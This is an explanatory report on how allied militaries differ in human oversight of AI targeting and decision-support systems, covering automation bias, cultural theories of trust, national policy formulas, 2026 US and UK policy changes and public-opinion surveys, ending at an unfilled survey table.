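# Cultural differences in human oversight of military AI among allies, and how to write shared guidelines

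## What human oversight means and how culture could affect it

Human oversight of military AI means the arrangements by which people direct, check, stop and answer for what an AI system does. The United States, the United Kingdom and NATO itself all call for it in published policy, though in different words, and their forces train and fight together. Anyone drafting a common guideline for a coalition therefore needs to know how much officers from different countries differ in how they use these systems, and why. Lawyers, soldiers and psychologists have all worked on this problem, and psychologists have studied how people come to trust machines for decades.

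AI now helps to choose targets, which has made the problem more urgent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other data to find targets. Twenty people using it in one US Army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

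### One recommendation, two sets of rules

A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, described in 2026 what this could look like in a coalition. An AI model built by a partner country recommends a strike to an Australian commander, with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours compiling the target's pattern of life. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty seconds for advice from the Australian legal officer. A partner legal officer waits on a second radio. The commander asks the Australian lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The lawyer hesitates for two seconds before giving an answer, which the contributor does not reveal. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

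If the partner is the United States, an American officer looking at the same screen works under American rules of engagement and a policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Australian officer answers to Australian rules and courts, and on the contributor's reading of the public record, Australia has not yet published a standard for recommendations of this kind. The same core principles of the law of war require both officers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. Allied policies differ on points those principles do not settle, such as how many people must check a machine's output, what training they need and what record they must leave.

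So far the difference comes from the rules. But the commander also has to decide how much to trust a score of 0.94, and whether to delay a partner's headquarters with questions when time is short. Two officers under identical rules might decide differently, and culture could be part of the reason.

### Where the human stands

Specialists usually describe oversight by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part after someone activates the system.

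The American government uses other categories. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets but lets an operator step in and end an attack. Just Security's commentary *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. Allies drafting shared guidelines could miss that the directive still counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. An ally that promises to keep humans on the loop could therefore field weapons that an ally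 promising never to field autonomous weapons could not.

The categories also depend on how a force uses its equipment. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. Two allies could buy the same drone and correctly place it in different categories.

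It can even be unclear who selected the target. The American directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. The White House ordered a revision of the directive in 2026.

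US policy does not require a "human in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often call it an American requirement. More human control is also not always safer. The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep both hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than even an elite pilot can. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft, and the flight manual, quoted in Kahn (2025), *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, tells the pilot to try "to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

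The system in the Australian case is a decision-support system, not a weapon. This kind of software recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Maven is another example, as are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition, so that label is almost no help in judging the quality of the oversight, and it is more useful to look at what people do with the advice. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour counts as being in the loop, but so does one who presses a button after a glance.

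### Right advice, wrong advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. Kahn and colleagues name the four possible results as follows.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Both can happen without AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

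Algorithm aversion gets less attention but can kill as many people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Making a machine more accurate does not eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. According to a research review that the same study cites, people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. They stop checking, presumably because they so rarely find a mistake.

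Both labels are easy to misapply. A person shows automation bias only if they could have noticed the error, so Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds of their experiment in which participants could see the right answer for themselves. The Australian commander cannot review sixteen hours of a partner's intelligence work in ninety seconds, so if the recommendation were wrong, the fault would lie mostly with whoever designed the procedure. Similarly, someone who rejects good advice from a machine may have nothing against machines and simply feel sure of their first answer.

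Researchers get round part of this difficulty by recording what people decided before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures of this kind, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance:

$$\text{AI-reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from wrong to right}}{\text{cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right}}$$

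$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong}}$$

A good overseer scores high on both AI-reliance and self-reliance, which requires being able to tell good advice from bad and being willing to act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance this way. An operator who accepts all of the machine's advice scores 1 on AI-reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and these scores are reversed for an operator who ignores it.

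Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and people can have one without the other. A tired operator may rely on a system without trusting it because there is no time to do anything else. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. A guideline should try to produce this kind of trust, but its success can only be judged by how people behave.

### Three things that go by the name of culture

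When people say that allies have different cultures of oversight, they may mean differences in written policy, public attitudes, or the habits of armed services and units. These can conflict within one country.

Governments consider treaties, courts, allies, arms makers and likely enemies when they write policy. A cautious directive may reflect a cautious public, a coalition agreement or a legal adviser's influence. Surveys try to measure attitudes, the values and norms that many people in a country share, which researchers call national culture. Organisational culture belongs to a service, a unit or a profession, and people acquire it through training and daily practice. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and find that doctrine and training made Patriot crews more inclined to trust the system and Aegis crews more inclined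 to trust the human. Both groups were American, so nationality cannot explain the difference.

An officer may refuse to act on an AI recommendation until a colleague has checked it. The reason could be a national rule, an upbringing in a society where people are slow to trust strangers and their machines, or a habit that the officer's regiment has drilled into recruits since long before AI. An observer at a joint exercise would see the same behaviour in all three cases, but whoever drafts the shared guideline would need to respond differently to each. Changing a rule means persuading a ministry, while joint training might change a drilled habit within weeks. A value that most people in the officer's country hold will probably outlast the exercise, so the guideline should leave room for it.

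### Theories of national culture and trust in machines

Research on national attitudes to automation has drawn mostly on two theories. The older one comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who used surveys of IBM employees to score countries on several dimensions. Chien, Lewis and Sycara worked with colleagues in Taiwan and Turkey and used three of these dimensions in *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (2016).

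Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. People from a society with high power distance might defer to a machine's recommendation if it seems to carry the authority of headquarters. Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by unknown or ambiguous situations. Its likely effect is harder to predict, because someone who dislikes ambiguity might distrust an opaque system or might welcome a definite answer from it. To study this, Chien and colleagues gave their participants a target finder that marked some images as likely to contain the target, some as unlikely and some as uncertain. Individualism is the extent to which members of a society are loosely tied to one another and put their own goals ahead of the group's. Its link to trust in machines is indirect. People in individualist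 societies tend to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, and the theory is that they treat software the same way.

The team chose the three countries for their contrasts. It rated the United States high on individualism, Turkey medium and Taiwan low. It rated the United States low, Taiwan medium and Turkey high on both power distance and uncertainty avoidance.

The newer theory sorts societies into dignity, face and honour cultures by where people get their sense of worth. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018) preferred it to Hofstede's dimensions because those describe values and do not directly predict behaviour. They derived a prediction about automation from each type of culture.

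| Type | Where common | Basis of self-worth | Predicted response to automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dignity** | Western Europe, North America | A person's own standards, with law to enforce agreements | Quick trust, until the system gives reason for doubt |
| **Face** | East Asia | Others' regard, within a stable hierarchy | Acceptance of advice from an authoritative source, even without understanding its basis |
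| **Honour** | Middle East, Latin America, Mediterranean countries | Reputation, which a person must claim and defend | Slow trust, and reluctance to use systems that are opaque or highly automated |

They also expected opacity to lower trust in every culture. The prediction about face is the most interesting for oversight because it concerns reliance more than trust. An officer might report only moderate trust in a system and still comply with it because of who issued it.

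There are reasons for caution even before considering the experiments. Both theories were developed to explain relations between people, so applying them to a path planner or a target finder is a guess, though a testable one. The categories are also loose. In the 2016 paper, Turkey, an honour culture, ranks above Taiwan, a face culture, on power distance, but in the 2018 paper the same team describes face cultures as high on that dimension and honour cultures as middling. Chien and colleagues also note that people in face cultures trust insiders far more than outsiders, but it is unclear whether a model built by an ally would count as an insider.

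The typology is also of limited use to NATO because it puts North America and Western Europe in one category, so it can't be used to predict how American, British, Dutch and German officers might differ. It could help explain differences with Turkey, perhaps with southern Europe, and with partners such as Japan and South Korea. But many of the disagreements that a coalition has to manage are between countries that the typology groups together.

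### Why a country's average says little about one officer

Suppose a survey asks soldiers in two countries to rate the statement "I would rely on this system" from 1 to 5, and one country averages 3.4 while the other averages 3.0. The gap shows that soldiers in the first country trust machines more only if the question works the same way in both countries. "Rely" may be a stronger word in one language than in the other, and people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale or agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Evidence of measurement invariance shows that differences like these are not distorting the comparison.

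Statisticians treat each answer as the product of a real attitude and the quirks of the question:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the answer, *η* (eta) is the person's actual trust, *λ* (lambda) is how strongly the question responds to trust, *τ* (tau) is the question's starting point, and *ε* (epsilon) is noise. Suppose true trust is 3 and *λ* is 1 in both countries, but *τ* is 0 in one and 0.4 in the other. The averages are then 3.0 and 3.4, and the whole gap comes from the question. To compare averages, researchers need evidence that *λ* and *τ* are the same in both countries. They test this by fitting the model twice, once with *λ* and *τ* free to vary between countries and once with them held equal. If the second version fits much worse, the averages are not comparable. Careful translation helps, and Chien and colleagues used Chinese and Turkish versions of their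 questionnaires, but even good translation alone does not establish invariance.

Even a real difference between national averages would reveal little about an individual operator. Suppose average trust in two countries differs by 0.3 of a standard deviation, with the usual bell-shaped spread in each. If one person were chosen at random from each country, the person from the more trusting country would score higher only about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the averages were equal.

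Officers are also not a random sample of citizens. Armed forces select and train them and promote some of them, and each step may move them away from the national average. The research samples are even further from that average. Chien and colleagues compared 120 participants from each country and had no validated way to measure how far each person held to a dignity, face or honour culture. The Americans came from information science and the Taiwanese and Turks from business, and the team acknowledged that such differences, or differences in experience with computers, might explain part of what it found. A planner who used such data to assign a trust level to a Turkish colonel would be making a mistake that the researchers warned against.

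### Interoperability and authority

Interoperability is the ability of allied forces to operate together. NATO long treated it as a technical matter of common message formats and ways of presenting data, according to *The Cultural Element in NATO Military Doctrines*, a study from Lithuania's military academy (Žotkevičiūtė-Banevičienė, 2022). A NATO technical report that the study quotes adds a "hard" layer of doctrine, command arrangements, rules of engagement and training, and a "soft" layer of language, ethics and social beliefs. The British army calls the soft layer "interoperability of the mind", and the German army calls it *Einheit im Denken* ("unity in thought").

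In the Australian case, the technical layer works and the partner's model delivers its recommendation, but it is unclear which state's rules decide whether the commander may act on it. Each state sets an authority threshold, meaning what it requires of a human before a system may attack in a given situation. A state may also impose a national caveat, which restricts what its forces may do within a coalition. Software that an ally built for its own officers may not show either. The contributor to The Cove believes that Australian commanders in coalitions already work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. This is one practitioner's judgment, and no survey supports it, but it is a plausible way for one country's rules to displace another's without anyone deciding that they should. The contributor's remedy includes a short script for the legal officer, who would ask before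 each strike whether Australian rules of engagement permit it, whatever standard the tool reflects.

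## Comparing what each ally's rules require of the human

A legal officer can tell a commander whether national rules permit a strike only if those rules cover the case, and allied governments have published little that does. Most describe the human's role in an attack with only a phrase or a short promise. The texts also differ in whom they bind and how strongly. A Pentagon directive binds the whole department, while a coalition agreement loosely binds a few political parties until the next election.

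| Country | What the state says it requires | What that rules out | Text and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No type of weapon | Pentagon directive, 2012, revised 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Weapons without such involvement, or outside human responsibility | Defence ministry policy, 2022; UN submission, 2024 |
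| France | A human command that assesses the situation and sets the weapon's limits | Weapons that can change their own rules and act without command | Minister's speech, 2019; ethics committee opinion, 2021 |
| Germany | Human control of lethal weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons wholly removed from human control | Coalition agreement, 2021 |
| Netherlands | "Meaningful human control" | Weapons without it | Government reply to its advisers, 2016 |
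| Australia | A "system of control" running from design to use | No type of weapon | Paper for UN talks, 2019 |
| Japan | Human involvement in lethal weapons | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Paper for UN talks, 2019; defence ministry guidelines, 2025 |
| South Korea | "Appropriate care" by personnel and senior oversight of high-consequence uses | No type of weapon | US-led political declaration, endorsed 2023 |
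| Canada | "Appropriate human involvement" in lethal force | No type of weapon | Defence policy, 2017 |

The allies' formulas are probably closer than they look. France's sounds strict because its defence minister, Florence Parly, said in 2019 that France would not hand decisions over life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. Two years later the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, considered what that would exclude and advised France to renounce weapons that can change their own rules for engaging targets and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command. Few commanders would want such a weapon. The committee accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with a good deal of autonomy inside limits that people set.

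The Dutch standard is also more permissive than its name suggests. Before the government adopted "meaningful human control", two advisory councils told it in 2015 that the loop can be narrow or wide. The narrow loop covers selecting and attacking a target. The wide loop also includes planning the operation, choosing the weapon and deciding to launch it, and the advisers thought people could keep meaningful control there even if nobody took part in the narrow loop. On that reading, an officer who studies an area carefully and then launches a weapon that finds its own targets there meets the Dutch standard, and could also claim to have exercised an appropriate level of human judgment under the American one.

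Meaningful human control still has diplomatic weight. Forty-two states joined a statement supporting it in September 2025, and an ally that signed would find it awkward to accept a coalition guideline built only on the American phrase. The standard is usually taken to mean that the human must understand the system, be able to intervene and be answerable for the result. None of these requirements appears in the American phrase, but the rules that implement it cover all three to some extent.

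### What lies beneath the American phrase

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the latest update was in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the update was not a major change and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

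Most of the text concerns design and approval. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its screen must show the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people responsible must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

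An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from a panel of three senior officials before formal development and again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If a military service later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment, the new version may need both approvals again.

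Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they aim at objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

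The directive gives machines more latitude where a human would be too slow and where the target is an object rather than a person. Officers from other allied countries might well make the same distinctions, so they are a promising starting point for a shared text.

The directive does not, however, apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or any system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, this excludes software such as Maven and the tool that recommended the strike to the Australian commander. The most detailed allied rule on human judgment therefore covers little of the AI that allied officers are most likely to encounter in a headquarters.

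Some Americans want to close the gap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called that a "big change". Until a similar provision becomes law, a coalition that adopts the American definitions will have the same gap.

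Australia, which issued an AI policy in March 2026, has a similar problem, as the commander's case showed. Japan's 2025 guidelines cover research and development. They sort AI-equipped systems by risk and put the riskier ones through legal and technical review, so they are more useful to an engineer than to an officer with ninety seconds to decide.

### The American turn of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a report by NPR. Three changes that matter to allies followed, one each in doctrine, policy and organisation.

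In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting manual, which lays out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, and the change became known in June, when Bloomberg News reviewed a copy for a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future shift from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is usually called a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

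The passage describes a possible future and does not authorise an officer to do anything new today. Under the same manual, forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting stresses that automation cannot replace human thinking. The manual calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but supplies none. Still, doctrine shapes training and procurement, and this chapter shows American planners what future to prepare for. The most recent public edition dates from 2018, so an allied drafter would have to ask Washington for the current one.

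Pentagon officials described the position differently. One told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, another said that Directive 3000.09 itself states that an operator has always been in the loop. The directive has no such requirement. Perhaps the officials were describing current practice, or using "in the loop" loosely to mean that some human is responsible. Either way, an ally that relied on these statements would expect a stricter rule than the one American officers must follow.

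The policy change began on 5 June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum calls for deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, two goals that could easily conflict.

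A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about how a hurried revision might affect American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker testing would lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in host countries. If an ally responded by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, an enemy would have a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with a system that the Pentagon had fielded too fast. Gallego also asked whether and how often allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory. Any ally that hosts American forces could ask Washington the same question.

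The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive had become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual. Officers and allies therefore have only the 2023 text to work from, knowing that a replacement is due or may already exist.

Reorganisation has moved faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations and said the president would receive a nominee for commander by 7 January. The Army separately plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according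 to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Some of the new command's powers may need legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass it soon.

Congress has meanwhile been trying to write the human-judgment standard into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would spell out what the standard requires (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in or stop its action, and revert to manual control. They would need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses,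 and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

This list closely matches the usual reading of meaningful human control. Monitoring data helps the operator understand the system, the termination and manual controls let the operator intervene, and the records help investigators establish who is responsible for a mistake. The committee kept the American phrase but included much of what supporters of "meaningful human control" want. Allies drafting a shared guideline might therefore agree on this list even if they cannot agree on which phrase to use.

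The bill's future is unclear. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the House version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, and the two chambers still had to agree on a joint text after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Congress has already passed a narrower measure on notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive, as part of the defence act for 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

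### What British policy permits

Britain has kept the same wording on human oversight while ministers question how strictly it should apply. At the end of May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop. In the next sentence he said Britain must be able to take the human out when required, because its adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported the remarks and said some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarized this as Britain considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets.

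The published policy contains no such requirement. The defence ministry's 2022 document *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This wording covers weapons that select targets, and calls only for people to be involved in a way that suits the circumstances. Carns therefore had some grounds for saying that these views were consistent with government policy. The minister gave the example of existing British missiles that fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

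Britain made one firmer commitment in a 2024 submission to the United Nations, saying that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that no state should. But it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. The commitment therefore depends on what counts as "context-appropriate". If a minister decided that human involvement at the planning stage was appropriate in some context, a weapon that then chose its own targets would arguably not count as fully autonomous.

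Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, though doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. The government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, but the 2022 formula was still in place at the end of May. Because the formula alone does not determine how much human involvement is appropriate, an ally working with British forces should ask what involvement they consider appropriate for a given weapon and mission.

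### How closely projects follow the rules

A written standard also has to reach the people who build the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. The auditors compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

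KJZZ reported that most of the officials had at least begun to follow the principles. But four said that their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the principles came in a memo and were not rules. That may partly explain the uneven results.

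The survey covered only ten of more than three hundred projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the failures are. It also did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. But it shows that a country can publish detailed standards while some of its own developers follow different ones. No comparable audit is available for the other allies in the table, so ranking countries by how strict their texts are could easily misrepresent how they rank in practice.

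### Do the differences come from culture?

Germany and Japan provide the best evidence that culture shapes allies' rules on military AI. Scholars use the term "strategic culture" for the beliefs about force that a country's politicians and soldiers inherit from its history. Both countries were aggressors in the Second World War, and both put legal limits on their armed forces afterwards. Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, and Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. Both have rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, as we would expect if strategic culture shaped their policies.

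But Britain and France have rejected them too, and both have nuclear weapons and have fought abroad repeatedly since 1945. If states with such different histories make similar promises, the promise alone is poor evidence of how a state's history affected its policy.

The timing of changes in Germany also fits the theory badly. German politicians argued for years over whether to arm the country's drones, long after Britain had armed its own. The Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, blocked the move in December 2020. They accepted it in a November 2021 coalition agreement with two other parties, and parliamentary committees approved the weapons in April 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the agreement and the approval, so it surely made the approval easier but cannot explain the Social Democrats' change of mind. German memory of the Second World War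 was much the same in 2021 as in 2020, but there had been an election and the party had to govern with different partners.

Memory may still explain why Germany took so long. Japan's case is similar. The text of Article 9 has not changed since 1947, but in December 2022 the cabinet, citing a worsening threat, adopted a strategy that allows strikes on missile bases in enemy territory. History seems to have shaped the original policy and made it politically harder to change, while the timing of the change depended on events. History can also affect policy through law. Once a generation has written its fears into a constitution or a court has ruled on them, later officers must obey even if they do not share those fears, and it is hard to tell whether culture or law is restraining them.

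Treaties do little to explain the differences between the allies' rules. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Every country in the table is a party except the United States, which has never ratified the protocol. But the Pentagon's directive also provides for a legal review of autonomous weapons, so not ratifying the protocol is a weak explanation for why the American approach stands apart. The protocol also cannot explain why the Dutch chose "meaningful human control" and the British chose a looser phrase, since both countries are parties to it.

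Threat is a more plausible explanation than culture for the differences between allies' rules. Carns argued from what adversaries would do, and a senior British military official had warned in a lecture the previous December that machines were already hunting people in Ukraine. Semafor reported that other NATO countries were also debating whether to relax such limits. South Korea, which faces a large hostile army across a land border, tested armed sentry robots there in 2010. South Korea and Japan would both count as face cultures, yet they took different approaches to autonomous weapons.

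The threat a country faces does not fully explain its rules either. The United States adopted its permissive formula in 2012, when it had no comparable enemy at its borders and two years before Russia first seized Ukrainian territory. Officials can also draw opposite conclusions from the same war. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Officials who fear Russia might disagree about whether the incident is a reason to build better autonomous weapons or to keep a person watching each one.

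Companies also influence policy, and sometimes they push for stricter limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. Since the company and the government are both American, a difference in national culture cannot explain why the company wanted a stricter limit.

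Americans also disagree along party lines. Democrats wrote most of the 2026 Senate bills on military AI, including the one the committee based its text on. But the committee's Republican majority accepted that text, and members of both parties worry that soldiers will lose essential skills if they rely on AI. The disagreement is therefore partly between the parties and partly between Congress and the Pentagon. The Senate committee's list of controls and the future described in the April targeting manual differ in substance at least as much as the published American and British formulas do.

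Between January and June 2026, the American government announced an AI-first force, approved new targeting doctrine and ordered a rewrite of its main policy, while British ministers began a review and raised the idea of removing the human. Values shared by most of a population do not usually change within six months, so these shifts probably came from a change of government, a war or a new technology.

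The formulas themselves did not change, which is a fair point in favor of the cultural explanation. The American one has lasted since 2012 under presidents of both parties, and even in 2026 Pentagon officials felt the need to tell reporters that a human is always in the loop. Carns said so too, before arguing for an exception. Officials in both countries evidently think their audiences expect to hear it. That could be a sign of shared values strong enough to limit what a government will admit to, if not yet what it will do. But a value that the Americans and the British share would not explain a difference between them.

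Nobody can measure how much each explanation contributes, because there are only nine countries and at least five overlapping explanations. Politics and threat best explain the timing of the recent changes. The best evidence for culture is how slowly Germany and Japan have moved, but its effect there is hard to separate from that of law. It is more useful for a drafter to know what would make an ally change its position. A German limit might change after an election, a Japanese one after a cabinet decision, and an American one through an unpublished Pentagon memo. A shared guideline should therefore record the date of every national rule it relies on and require each ally to tell the others when its rule changes.

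## Finding out what allied publics will accept

Governments change their rules partly because of what voters will accept, and they answer to voters for what a coalition does. In November 2019 the Dutch defence minister admitted that a 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija, in Iraq, had killed about 70 people, and then faced a motion of no confidence in parliament. Spain pulled its troops out of Iraq in 2004, within weeks of an election won by a party that had opposed the war. A government can also stay in a coalition but restrict its forces with national caveats. If voters in one country turn against the use of AI in strikes, its allies could lose the use of its aircraft or bases during an operation, even if their shared guideline is carefully drafted.

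Public opinion can also influence policy before anyone protests. In *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, Jungherr (2026) points out that policymakers live among the public they serve and may share its doubts about technology. In *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, Masuhr and Schaal (2026) of the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies describe public acceptance of military AI as subject to a tension between the perception of threat and the need for democratic legitimacy, which they expect to matter greatly for German security.

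### Nine countries, six uses of AI

The best evidence on what allied publics accept comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For the study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Seven of the countries belong to NATO, and the other two are Taiwan and China.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three non-lethal uses are analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses are identifying potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Within each group, the AI takes over more of the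 decision from one use to the next.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Disrupting communications | Identifying targets | Suggesting attacks | Destroying units unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
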